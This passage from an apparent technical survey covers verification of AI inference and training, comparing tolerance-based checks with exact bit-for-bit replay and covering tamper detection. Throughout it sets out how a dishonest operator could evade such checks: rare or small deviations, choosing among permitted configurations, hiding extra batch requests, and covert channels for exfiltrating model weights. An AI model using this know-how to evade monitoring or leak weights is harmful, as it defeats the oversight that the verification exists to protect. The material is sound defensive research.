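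With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of what they could otherwise send. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The attacker can go faster and get caught, or stay hidden and end up with a model that may be out of date. This is the clearest case in which a tighter check deters a well-funded attacker without any penalty. The effect on honest operators is less clear, because the abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, and the introduction gives 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower. The method also assumes that the attacker has altered the software that runs the model, so it does not stop a model from leaking its own weights as part of its normal behaviour.

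### How small deviations add up

A prover that repeats a small deviation runs into a different problem, since the verifier can add up the evidence. Suppose each check yields a difference that consists of honest noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, plus a constant bias *b* from the tampering. Because the bias adds up faster than the noise, after *N* independent checks it stands out by

*z* = *Nb* / (σ√*N*) = *b*√*N* / σ

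A bias of a tenth of a standard deviation (0.1σ) is far too small for any workable tolerance to catch in one check. Over 900 checks it adds up to 90σ, while the typical noise in the total is 30σ, so the total is three standard errors from zero. An honest prover's total would be that far from zero in the same direction about once in 740 tries.

The verifier needs (*z*σ/*b*)² checks to find a bias of *b*. Changing the threshold for individual checks doesn't affect this number, because the sum doesn't use that threshold. Cutting the noise σ tenfold reduces the number a hundredfold, so switching to a more precise number format helps more here than in any single comparison.

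Karvonen and colleagues accumulate evidence over many tokens throughout, because a single token usually carries too little. Their token test needed 300 tokens to recognise 4-bit compression, and comparing activations instead cut that to two. The prover sends a short fingerprint of the model's activations, made by projecting them onto random directions, and the verifier compares it with its own. But a prover could write any text, run the correct model over it, and send flawless fingerprints, which would prove only that the activations fit the text. The token test catches this because it checks whether the model chose the words.

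Accumulating evidence over many checks fails when tampering is rare. If the prover shifts one result in 10,000 by 2σ, the average bias is 0.0002σ, and the verifier needs 225 million checks to detect it at three standard errors. Karvonen and colleagues cap each token's score so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average, but the cap also limits how much one blatantly wrong token can contribute. They report that scoring rules that give more weight to rare large deviations do modestly better at finding rare bugs.

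If each rare deviation is large enough to set off the alarm, the verifier can look for a single one instead of relying on averages. If a fraction *p* of results are tampered with and each check has a miss rate *m*, then *n* random checks catch at least one tampered result with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *m*))^*n*. When the miss rate is negligible, a 95% chance of catching a prover takes about 300 checks if it tampers with 1% of its results and about 3,000 if it tampers with 0.1%. A miss rate of 0.5 doubles both numbers, and a miss rate of 0.99 multiplies them by a hundred.

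The square-root rule also fails when honest errors are biased, because it assumes that they point in random directions. Cankaya found that these errors are repeatable and characteristic of a set-up, which gives good reason to doubt that assumption. If a library update shifts honest results by 0.05σ in one direction, an honest prover's average error will be three standard errors from zero after 3,600 checks. The verifier then also needs a tolerance for the average, and further checks will not shrink it.

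*MarginGate* (2026) shows the size of such a bias by counting how often a token changes when only the batch shape changes. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, the rate was 0.36% on one set of mathematics problems, 0.45% on another and 0.59% on programming tasks. If cheating added 0.1 percentage points to a known honest rate of 0.45%, the excess would reach three standard errors after about 40,000 tokens. But an honest prover whose customers switched from mathematics to programming could show a rise more than twice as large. The verifier therefore has to know the honest rate for each kind of work before it can interpret an excess.

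### What a mismatch proves

A prover that fails a check will usually have an explanation, and covert adversaries care a good deal about whether anyone believes it. The check shows that two sets of numbers differ, but not why. For instance, a bug in Anthropic's serving software stopped it from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. That might have looked very like tampering to an outside verifier. Rinberg and colleagues count it as an advantage that their detector flags both bugs and attacks. This is useful to engineers but a nuisance for anyone who has to assign blame.

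How much an alarm proves depends on how common cheating is. Suppose one claim in 1,000 is dishonest and the check catches all of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the rate Karvonen and colleagues used in their tests, about ten honest claims set off the alarm for every dishonest one, so only 9% of alarms come from cheating. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, 91% do. The miss rate matters far less. If the check misses half the cheats at that lower false-alarm rate, 83% of alarms still come from cheating.

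A verifier that wants its accusations to be believed should care first about false alarms. Lowering the threshold into the honest noise catches more cheats, but it also makes each alarm easier to dismiss as noise. Reducing the noise before lowering the threshold makes each alarm more convincing. Repeating the check can also help, since two independent alarms at a 1% false-alarm rate are as strong evidence as one at 0.01%. But a mismatch caused by the prover's library version will recur every time, so repeating the check adds nothing unless the verifier changes its own set-up to match.

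Aumann and Lindell require *detection accuracy*: the chance of accusing an honest party must be negligible, because otherwise a party caught cheating can blame an anomaly in the protocol. A check with a false-alarm rate of 1%, or even 0.01%, doesn't meet that requirement. They also address cheaters who might blame a computer crash. If everyone has to save each message to disk before continuing, a crashed machine can restart where it left off, so a cheater would have to claim that the crash also destroyed the disk at the critical moment, which would look very suspicious.

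Cankaya applies the same approach to rounding. Most causes of honest noise are fixed features of the set-up, which the prover can declare once. The batch size changes from moment to moment, but logging it takes only one integer per pass through the model. The verifier can copy each condition the prover declares, so that condition can no longer explain a mismatch. In Karvonen and colleagues' test of Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the verifier could have used a narrower band if the prover had named its GPU. Some causes are harder to copy. Cankaya found that one kernel for compressed models adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so a prover that uses it has a genuine excuse for a mismatch until the rules forbid the kernel. A prover can also still blame hardware faults, however narrow the band is.

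Yao and colleagues leave a similar opening when new chips or libraries push honest results outside the old thresholds. They suggest settling the dispute and then updating the thresholds, but a patient cheat could present its tampering as a new configuration and ask for looser thresholds. Their other suggestion, a list of approved configurations calibrated in advance, is safer because the prover has to ask before using a new one.

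Whoever finds a mismatch must also be able to prove it to others. Asharov and Orlandi point out that in plain covert security, only the victim knows about the cheating. A citizen who catches a large company can't prove it to a judge, because the citizen could have forged the record. Asharov and Orlandi therefore add a certificate that anyone can verify and nobody can forge against an innocent party. By their inequality, if a cheater gains 1 from cheating and loses 1 when exposed privately, the verifier needs an ε above 50%. If the cheater loses 19 when exposed publicly, 5% is enough. The certificate also must not reveal the victim's private data, which is a problem for a customer whose evidence is a confidential prompt.

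TAO comes close to this arrangement. It puts the thresholds on a public record before any dispute, and a committee re-runs only the disputed operator and votes. The way committee members are paid is a weakness. In a random audit, they share part of the penalty if they find the prover guilty and receive a service fee if they don't, so a larger penalty increases the reward for a conviction. This could sway votes, especially on borderline mismatches. To rule this out, Yao and colleagues assume that most of the committee is honest.

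All this is a reason for a verifier not to punish every anomaly. Suppose a verifier re-ran 300-token answers and required every token to match. If the honest flip rates in *MarginGate* held, between 66% and 83% of honest answers would fail. An agreement between two rival states would not last long on those terms. An honest state would face the same accusations as a cheating one, so it would gain nothing by being honest, and both would learn to ignore alarms.

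It is practical to agree in advance how many unexplained mismatches are normal, and to investigate only above that number. This allowance lets some cheating go uninvestigated, and how much depends on the honest mismatch rate. With 1,000 checks a month and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about ten honest mismatches are normal. The parties might open an investigation at 20, which an honest prover would reach about once in 300 months. A cheat that adds five detectable mismatches a month would stay below 20 in nearly nine months out of ten. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the parties could open an investigation at two, with about one wrongful investigation in 200 months, and the same cheat would trigger one in 96% of months. A verifier can get this improvement only by lowering the noise. If it tightens the threshold alone, honest mismatches increase and the allowance has to grow to cover them.

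## The case for requiring an exact match

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argues that the verifier often doesn't need a tolerance. The set-up determines most rounding errors, so a verifier who knows the set-up can reproduce them and reject any result that differs by even a single bit.

### Deterministic but not invariant

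A computation is *deterministic* if repeating it under the same conditions always gives the same bits. It is *invariant* to a condition, such as the batch size, if the bits stay the same when that condition changes. The software that runs language models is mostly deterministic but rarely invariant. Customers never see the batch size, so they can't tell whether an output changed because the batch size changed or because the software is nondeterministic.

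Real randomness can enter through *atomic addition*. A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, and some kernels let each thread add its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it is ready. Which thread finishes first depends on the state of the memory, the clock speed and the temperature of the chip. The order of addition therefore changes from run to run, and recording the settings is not enough to reproduce it. According to Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), a language model's forward pass usually contains no atomic addition.

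Cankaya tested this on rented NVIDIA GPUs with two common packages for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without changing their code or turning on settings that force determinism. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya repeated each run and measured the distance between the two runs' token log-probabilities, and in some tests between their hidden states. In comparisons of text generation, both runs processed the same tokens.

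The distance was exactly zero when these conditions matched:

- the GPU model
- the software versions, including the attention code
- the number format of the weights and the kernel that handles it
- the number of GPUs that share the work of each layer
- the batch size

Differences between individual chips didn't affect the results. Cankaya ran Qwen 2.5 7B ten times on each of seven GPU products, and the ten runs on each product matched. Two forms of the A100 matched each other, as did two forms of the H100 and the newer H200. The A100 and the A40 did not match, although NVIDIA sells both as part of its Ampere generation, so knowing the generation isn't enough to predict a match. Neither spreading the model's layers over one, two or four A100s nor varying the content of the other requests in the batch changed the bits.

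Only some models with integer weights broke the pattern. A version of Qwen3-8B compressed with a method called GPTQ gave the same bits every time under one of vLLM's kernels. When Cankaya turned that kernel off, vLLM switched to one that uses atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large model with 4-bit integer weights, also varied from run to run, and Cankaya traced this to the same stage of the computation. So the exception affects at least one widely known model, although a different kernel may remove it.

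### Imitating the prover's GPU

Replay is simplest when the verifier owns the same GPU model as the prover. For other cases, Cankaya wrote an emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts how a GPU will round. To do this, it must first copy the chip's arithmetic. An A100 lines up the products it is adding in a 26-bit window, drops any bits that fall outside it, and adds the rest as integers. For functions such as the exponential, NVIDIA chips look up approximate answers, which can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last place. Cankaya ran the chip's exponential function on every possible 32-bit input and saved the outputs in a 4-gigabyte table.

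The emulator also has to follow the order in which the software chains these steps. NVIDIA's standard matrix library, cuBLAS, picks a kernel according to the shape of the matrices. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in its choices and catalogued them instead.

On Qwen3-4B, the emulator matched NVIDIA's open-source kernels bit for bit at every length Cankaya tried, from 64 to 8,000 tokens. It matched 71 million intermediate values from an attention block on the A100, and it matched the feed-forward blocks (the other main part of each layer) on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. Cankaya also reproduced a full pass through all 36 layers.

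Matching cuBLAS, which PyTorch uses by default, is harder. For a 100-token input on the H100, cuBLAS selected a proprietary kernel, and 37.9% of the values in one multiplication differed, mostly by one or two units in the last place. Tests at 250 tokens and above showed no mismatch. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. Cankaya read the code of one such model and found no operation that the emulator lacks, which is encouraging but doesn't replace running the emulator on the model. The emulator doesn't cover training either, and some training kernels use atomic additions.

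Emulation on a CPU is slow, but the verifier only needs to recompute a sample of the answers. In Cankaya's smaller estimate, it recomputes 3,200 answers a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. That gives a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its answers, however many answers the prover gives in total. The work takes about three high-end server CPUs by raw arithmetic, and at least 30 with the overhead of emulation.

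Cankaya's larger estimate, for 32,000 answers of 100,000 tokens each, is 275 CPUs, assuming they run at peak speed. At the 60% utilisation that Cankaya uses for the smaller estimate, it would be nearly 460, or about 4,600 with the overhead. That is more than the "tens to hundreds" in Cankaya's conclusion, though still modest next to a data centre with 100,000 GPUs.

For an exact match, the prover can commit to one hash of the last layer's hidden state at the last token of a long answer instead of storing all its activations. This works because nearly all the earlier arithmetic feeds into that state. As with activation fingerprints, the verifier still has to check separately that each token follows from the recomputed logits.

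### What each route costs

Cankaya's approach leaves the prover's software unchanged and requires only a log. Others change the arithmetic so that fewer conditions affect the result. Thinking Machines replaced kernels that split sums differently depending on batch size with *batch-invariant* ones, which always split them the same way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another package for serving models, builds on that work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant, deterministic kernels that produce the same bits in training and in use. The largest of those models has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the technique isn't limited to small models.

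*LLM-42* mostly avoids writing new kernels. The server generates text in the usual fast way, then replays the candidate tokens with sums of a fixed shape. It keeps the tokens that are certain to come out the same in every run and regenerates the rest.

None of these methods makes an A100 and an H100 produce identical results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RepOps, a library that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. RepOps adds the terms within each entry of a product matrix one after another, but the GPU can still compute many entries at once and in any order, because each entry is a separate sum.

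*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove numerical differences between GPUs. The trainer computes in FP64, a 64-bit format, and rounds to FP32 after each layer, which eliminates most of the differences. Values near a rounding boundary can still round differently on different GPUs, so the trainer logs which way it rounded them and the auditor rounds the same way.

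| Route | Reported cost | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Log the conditions and replay (Cankaya) | One extra integer per pass for the prover | The same GPU model and software, or an emulator |
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines) | About 20% of throughput, or 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test | The same GPU model and software |
| Batch-invariant kernels (*DeepSeek-V4*) | "Minimal" | The same kernels |
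| Replay and roll back (*LLM-42*) | Grows with the share of traffic that needs determinism | A fixed shape for the replay |
| Fixed order on every GPU (Arun and colleagues) | 58 to 98% more time for Llama inference on an A100 | FP32, and a single GPU |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor | Higher precision, and storage for the log |

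These figures use different baselines, and some are second-hand. The 20% loss is Cankaya's summary of the Thinking Machines work, while the timing comes from a summary on OpenAI's developer forum. The two can't come from the same test, because a 20% loss of throughput would lengthen a 26-second job to about 33 seconds. "Minimal" is DeepSeek's own assessment, as Cankaya reports it.

The RepOps figures use PyTorch in FP32 as the baseline, and Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 took about twice as long as BF16. A customer moving from BF16 to RepOps might therefore wait nearly four times as long for answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama took 374% more time on a smaller GPU, a T4 with 16 gigabytes of memory, and 67% more on an A100. Arun and colleagues say in their introduction that large matrix multiplications take less than 30% longer, but their measurements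 settle at about 35% on the T4 and 60 to 70% on an RTX 3090.

Recorded rounding takes less time but a lot of storage. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, for 100 passes through 50,000 pictures, or about 78,000 steps. At 91 to 96 megabytes per step, the compressed log adds up to more than 7 terabytes, while the model itself would fit in about 92 megabytes. Fine-tuning the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Shakespeare needed a log of roughly 40 gigabytes. The auditor used at most one in 11 million of the logged entries, so a better way of predicting which ones matter could make the log much smaller. Arun and colleagues object that differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay small enough for the rounding to absorb. They always did in the tests, which covered all pairs of three older NVIDIA GPUs.

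### The objection from mixed hardware

Yao and colleagues reject exact replay for TAO. They argue that it means giving up mature vendor libraries, redesigning parallel sums by hand, and constraining chips that are nondeterministic by design. TAO runs the vendor's kernels unmodified and adds 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B, although it already has the overhead of running in FP32. Karvonen and colleagues built their test for a similarly mixed market.

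Much of this objection applies to replacement kernels and not to Cankaya's approach, which uses the vendor's libraries as they are. Yao and colleagues' claim about the chips themselves looks too strong. They hold that parallel execution still reorders operations after the software has fixed its kernels, and that even one GPU can give different results on repeated runs. Cankaya found such differences only with kernels that use atomic additions, which fits Thinking Machines' test of repeated multiplications.

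Exact matching is still difficult in practice. In an open market where anyone with a graphics card can join, a volunteer with an RTX 4090 can't replay an A100's work bit for bit, and Cankaya's emulator covers only a handful of NVIDIA products. Closed models are also a problem because the verifier needs the exact weights and software. Srivastava and colleagues accept that an auditor can check such a model only if the trainer is willing to share it. Exact matching suits a verifier who can dictate the set-up, such as a large customer or the other party to a treaty.

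A verifier that uses the same GPU model as the prover and requires an exact match can often detect undeclared requests in a batch, which a verifier with different hardware would miss however carefully it set its tolerance. Cankaya ran models on an A100, replayed them on an H100 and misreported one condition at a time, to see whether the discrepancy exceeded the ordinary difference between the two GPUs. Misreporting the attention code made the discrepancy 10.5 times as large as usual when the model was processing a prompt and 5 times as large when it was generating text. Reporting one compression method as another made it 27 and 21 times as large. But misreporting the batch size, as a prover hiding extra requests would, left it almost unchanged, at 1.08 and 1.03 times, and so did misreporting the number of GPUs per layer.

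### Where only an exact match will do

Some checks can't work with a tolerance. Comparing hashes, for example, shows whether two results are equal but not whether they are close. Verde, a system built by Arun and colleagues, relies on comparing hashes. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers, and each provider hashes its checkpoints (saved copies of the model) along the way. If the final hashes differ, a referee compares the earlier ones to find the first training step where the providers' results differ. The referee then finds the first operator in that step on which they disagree and recomputes only that operator, which takes about a hundredth of the compute of running the model. If the providers log 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

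The search works because two exact runs that start equal and end unequal must have a first operator where the inputs match but the outputs differ. At least one provider got that operator wrong, and the referee can see which. With a tolerance, two runs can stay within the limit at every operator and still finish far apart, so the search may find no faulty operator. TAO handles this by treating everything before the first excessive difference as agreed. If its theoretical bounds don't settle the dispute over the last operator, TAO needs an honest majority on a committee, whereas Verde needs one honest provider. If every provider cheats, Verde's client accepts a wrong result.

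Cryptographic proofs of correct computation also require the computation to be deterministic, but they remain far too slow for large models. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

Long training runs also make a strong case for an exact match, because each step carries forward the rounding errors of the last. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, standard FP32 training runs on different GPUs drifted further apart over time. With recorded rounding, the trainer's and auditor's weights stayed identical through all 78,000 steps of ResNet-50 training. An auditor can then retrain from any saved checkpoint, and the result must match the next checkpoint exactly, however many steps separate them.

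An exact match also removes the slack a prover could use to send secret messages. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider a data centre under an international agreement, whose operator might want to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. They start from Rinberg and colleagues' check, which leaves about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues estimated more than 200 days, but for a service that sends about 1 terabyte a day, while this cluster could send about 70. If the check allows only one token at each position, the choice of tokens can't carry a message.

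An exact match rules out flipped tokens only in the answers that somebody checks, which weakens the argument that it is needed to prevent a single harmful answer. If a prover tampers with one answer in a million, a random sample of 3,200 has a 0.3% chance of including it, with or without a tolerance. A customer who fears one bad answer has to re-run every answer that matters, which doubles the compute. For those answers, an exact match catches a flipped token that any tolerance above the noise could miss, because the choice between two tokens may depend on a difference smaller than the noise.

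Sanctions call for a finding that nobody can dispute. Srivastava and colleagues design their audit to convince a judge who has very little computing power. The auditor has to name the stretch of training where the trainer's weights first departed from the auditor's, and the judge can repeat that stretch and compare hashes. Because the hashes must match exactly, neither side can claim that a difference was within normal limits. This also protects the trainer against false accusations by the auditor.

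A logging error can still lead the verifier to accuse an honest prover of tampering. If the log records a batch of 12 requests as 11, the replay will probably fail. The verifier could try neighbouring batch sizes and drop the accusation if one of them matches, but it would then be accepting any of several results.

### What an exact match leaves open

An exact match confirms that the prover ran the declared model, but a harmful model also reproduces exactly, including any backdoors. Möller and colleagues built weights whose predictions depend on the type of GPU. A verifier replaying these weights on the declared GPU would get the same altered prediction as the prover and approve it.

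The check also misses work that leaves no trace in the output. Cankaya lists undeclared batch elements among the main threats, and exact replay often but not always exposes them. In Cankaya's tests, results stopped depending on batch size when a model read a prompt longer than about 4,000 tokens. In text generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical bits. Batch-invariant kernels make the gap permanent because they are designed to make the output independent of the batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels that aren't invariant, so that a false batch size would show in the output.

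A prover could also run a separate program without declaring it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator has to account for everything that leaves. This would make it hard to get the hidden program's results out, but wouldn't stop the program from running.

Hardware faults can still produce mismatches without tampering. Cankaya and colleagues take a failure rate from Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. In these cases the computation stopped. A false accusation would require a chip that keeps running but returns a wrong number, and the interruption rate is little help in estimating how often that happens.

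Suppose silent errors were just as common. The daily sample of 3,200 answers takes less than three GPU-hours to generate at 2,000 tokens a second, so a silent error would cause a mismatch in it about once in 50 years. A chip that keeps returning wrong numbers until someone replaces it could spoil far more answers than this estimate allows. A training run the size of Meta's would contain hundreds of silent errors, and each would alter every later step. Exact reproducibility at least makes these errors visible, because a trainer who repeats a step and gets different bits knows that something has failed.

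A dishonest prover can also exploit hardware faults. It can cut an answer short, blame the hardware, and encode a message in the point where it stops. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could send 13 bits per failure for answers of up to 8,000 tokens, or about a kilobit a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That is tiny compared with 40 megabits a second, and an unusual number of failures would attract attention.

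The largest remaining gap is the prover's freedom to choose its configuration. If the rules permit *C* configurations and the prover can choose after seeing the input, it can compute the result under each and keep the one it prefers. This gives it up to log₂*C* bits of choice per pass, or up to 6 bits with 64 permitted batch sizes. But most of these choices lead to the same token. *MarginGate* found that changing the batch shape flipped between 0.36% and 0.59% of tokens. With two shapes to choose from and one bit at each token that flips, the text could carry about 0.005 bits per token, a twentieth of the slack in a tolerant check. Anyone who could also read the log would see which configuration the prover chose for each pass.

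Allowing custom kernels would make *C* far larger, since the prover could write a kernel that adds numbers in whatever order suited it. The verifier would need to approve the kernels before the prover sees any input.

Recorded rounding has the same weakness in training. The trainer makes every rounding decision that the auditor copies, and *n* such decisions allow 2^*n* different models, or *n* bits of choice. In the GPT-2 audit, the auditor copied about 21 decisions per step on average, or some 45,000 over the whole run. Srivastava and colleagues reply that the trainer can't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, and that rounding changes the final model less than shuffling the training data does. But that comparison measures accidental differences, and a trainer who knew which GPU the auditor would use could choose each one deliberately. In their tests, coarser rounding eliminated the copied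 decisions with little effect on the model's performance.

For inference, the prover could commit to its configuration before it sees the prompt, but the batch size depends on how many customers are waiting. Cankaya and colleagues use a joint coin flip to fill in the free fields of network packets. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal them, and the combination decides the value. The same method could pick among permitted configurations, if the operator can accept a batch size that doesn't depend on load. With batch-invariant kernels, batch size would not affect the output, so the prover could not use it to influence the result, but the verifier could no longer use the output to tell how many requests the batch held.

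## How far outputs can be moved through logits and activations

Many verifiers can't require an exact match, because their hardware differs from the prover's or the prover won't disclose its setup. They need to know how far a prover can change a model's output while staying within the tolerance. Yao and colleagues ran the most direct test of this on their own protocol, TAO.

### How TAO checks a run

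In TAO, the model's owner first writes the model as a graph of operators and publishes one hash for the weights and another for the graph. Each hash is the root of a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes that lets anyone check a single entry without seeing the others. The four models Yao and colleagues tried have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators each.

The owner then calibrates the tolerances by running 50 sample inputs on four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For each operator, the owner compares the outputs of every pair of GPUs number by number and records the size of the differences at 22 percentiles from the 1st to the 100th. The cap at each percentile is the largest value found for any input and any pair, multiplied by a safety factor of 3. Doing the same for relative differences gives each operator 44 caps in all. Leaving out any one input barely changed these profiles,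 but Yao and colleagues report this only for the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles, and false alarms are more likely to come from the largest differences.

When a customer sends a request, the prover runs the model and posts a commitment to the model, input, output and set-up. The result stands unless somebody objects within a fixed time. A challenger who re-runs the model and finds differences above the caps can open a dispute, which proceeds like this:

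1. The prover cuts the graph into slices and commits to the numbers that enter and leave each one.
2. The challenger recomputes the slices in order and names the first whose output breaks the caps. By doing so, the challenger accepts everything before it.
3. The parties repeat this inside the named slice until a single operator remains, with its inputs agreed.
4. The challenger compares that operator's output with a worst-case rounding bound. If any number lies outside the bound, the prover loses. Otherwise a committee re-runs the operator and votes on whether the output meets the caps.

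With two slices per round, a dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds. The challenger did between 46% and 100% as much computation as one full run of the model.

### What the attack test found

Yao and colleagues assumed a prover who knows the model, the input and the caps, and who can add a deviation to the output of every operator. An optimiser searched for the deviations that would most raise a chosen rival answer relative to the winning one while keeping each operator within its tolerance. For each input, they ranked the rival answers by how far they trailed the winner, divided the ranking into fifths, and drew one target at random from each fifth. For each of three models, this gave 1,250 attempts against the calibrated caps and 2,500 against the rounding bounds.

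The table covers targets in the nearest fifth. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then how much the failed attempts narrowed the gap on average, in logits.

| Tolerance | BERT-large (text classifier) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) | Qwen3-8B (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated caps | 0%, 0.02 | 0%, 0.31 | 0%, 0.77 |
| Caps loosened twofold | 0%, 0.04 | 0%, 0.62 | 0%, 1.45 |
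| Caps loosened threefold | 0%, 0.06 | 0%, 0.94 | 0%, 2.05 |
| Probabilistic rounding bound | 0%, 0.71 | 0%, 0.50 | 2.4%, 7.31 |
| Deterministic rounding bound | 58.6%, 8.34 | 0%, 2.67 | 12.6%, 18.9 |

No attempt got past the calibrated caps, in this fifth or any other, even when Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold. With no successes in 1,250 attempts, the true success rate for targets of this kind is probably below about 0.25%. The rounding bounds did worse. Only the probabilistic version held attacks on BERT-large to a 0% success rate, although Yao and colleagues attribute that result to the rounding bounds in general.

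The 12.6% for Qwen3-8B probably understates what the deterministic bound allows. The failed attempts had closed 98% of the gap on average, so many must have stopped just short of a tie. The early-stopping rule may be partly responsible, since it ends an attempt once the gap is below 0.1% of its original size and no longer changing.

It isn't entirely clear whether the caps in the first row include the safety factor of 3, because Yao and colleagues use one symbol for both that factor and the scaling in their results. If the caps leave it out, the row "loosened threefold" is just the check as deployed. The false-alarm results suggest that the caps include it. Without the factor, each cap would be the largest difference seen in 50 inputs, and the chance that 1,000 new honest inputs would all stay below even one such cap is about 5%. Each operator has 44 caps, yet Yao and colleagues saw no false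 alarms at any scaling.

### What a tighter cap gained

Within the calibrated range, the prover's reach grew almost in proportion to the tolerance. On Qwen3-8B, doubling the caps multiplied the reach by 1.9, and tripling them multiplied it by 2.7. On the two classifiers, the reach was proportional to the tolerance to within rounding. If the same holds below the calibrated caps, removing the safety factor would cut the reach on Qwen3-8B from 0.77 logits to about 0.26.

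Tightening the tolerance reduces the reach much less when the tolerance is loose. Halving the probabilistic bound on Qwen3-8B reduced the reach by only a fifth, from 7.31 to 5.87 logits. The calibrated caps for language models are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the rounding bounds, but the reach against them was only about ten times smaller. The two kinds of tolerance aren't strictly comparable, because the caps limit the whole distribution of errors and the bounds limit each number separately. Still, a verifier who starts from a very loose tolerance should expect the first large cut to reduce the reach less than proportionally.

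The earlier estimate of how far a cheat could move the logits was too low for a check that examines operators one at a time. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, honest FP32 runs on different GPUs changed the gap between the top two tokens by about 0.00004 logits. The estimate was that a cheat using errors of that size could produce a shift of 0.0023 logits by perturbing 4,096 numbers, or 0.04 by perturbing a million. Yao and colleagues' optimiser reached 0.77, probably because it could adjust thousands of operators at once and because the caps are based on the largest honest errors, with a safety factor on top.

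A challenger who compared the final logits would notice a shift of 0.77 at once and could open a dispute. But the dispute would narrow to one operator whose inputs both sides agree on, and that operator's deviation would be within its caps. Under the current rules, the committee would apparently have to accept the result. The attack test doesn't settle this, because it applies the caps to each operator and doesn't simulate a dispute. A rule that let the committee re-run the whole model and compare final logits would fix this, but every member would have to do a full run.

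### Near ties

The 0% success rate mostly reflects how far the targets were behind the top token. On Qwen3-8B, a movement of 0.77 logits closed 4.2% of the gap to the nearest targets, so those targets were about 18 logits behind, or tens of millions of times less likely.

This follows from how Yao and colleagues drew the targets. Qwen3-8B chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens, so the nearest fifth contains about 30,000. A random draw from that group would pick the runner-up about once in 30,000 inputs, and the test used 250. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about near ties.

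In Cooper and colleagues' tests, about 1% of tokens led the runner-up by less than 0.1 logits, and the share grew in proportion to the gap. If that continues up to 0.77 logits, a prover who respects the calibrated caps could reach the runner-up for around 8% of tokens. Loosening the caps threefold would raise this to about 20%, and tightening them threefold would reduce it to under 3%. These figures are guesses that combine results from different models and assume the prover can move the gap to a runner-up as easily as the gap to a distant token. It may be harder, since tokens with close logits often have similar weights in the model's last layer.

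The test also ran in FP32, so its 0% result doesn't carry over to BF16, which many companies use to serve models. Honest BF16 noise moves the top-two gap more than a thousand times as far as FP32 noise does. Caps calibrated on BF16 runs would therefore be much wider, and might well be as loose as the rounding bounds, under which some attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded even against distant targets.

Yao and colleagues propose a rule for near ties. When the gap between the leading tokens falls within an agreed band, a procedure fixed in advance chooses between them, such as alphabetical order or a hash of public data. The prover then has no choice inside the band. But if the band is 0.1 logits wide, for example, two honest parties can still disagree about whether a gap of 0.1 falls inside it, just as they could disagree before about which of two tied tokens was ahead. A prover could also push a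 gap of 0.5 into the band, so that the procedure decides. A band wide enough to cover a reach of 0.77 would let the procedure decide about 8% of all tokens, and it would sometimes choose one less than half as likely as the best. The rule helps honest parties agree, but it is a weak defence against deliberate deviation.

### Checking the tokens

Karvonen and colleagues check the text that the prover returns, using a method called Token-DiFR. To choose a token at random, common serving software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest sum. If the prover and verifier generate those numbers from the same seed, any disagreement must come from the logits. Token-DiFR measures how far the sum for the prover's token falls below the sum for the verifier's choice. The score is zero if the two tokens match.

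The share of tokens that match, reported as over 98%, varies with the model and the set-up. Two models with 8 billion parameters matched on 99% of tokens in every honest set-up tested. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on 95 to 98% when the set-ups differed and nearly 100% when they were the same. But a model compressed to 4 bits still matched on 92 or 93% of tokens, so one matching token is very weak evidence of honesty.

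A single mismatch is also weak evidence of cheating. With Qwen3-8B, even when the prover and verifier used the same type of GPU, one honest token in 1,000 scored more than 0.21 logits below the verifier's choice, and one in 10,000 scored more than 1.89 below. Another one in 2,000 was not on the verifier's list of permitted tokens. Rounding alone can hardly move a logit by 1.89. The likely cause is the filter that removes improbable tokens before sampling, because a tiny numerical difference can push a token across the filter's cut-off and change which tokens can be sampled.

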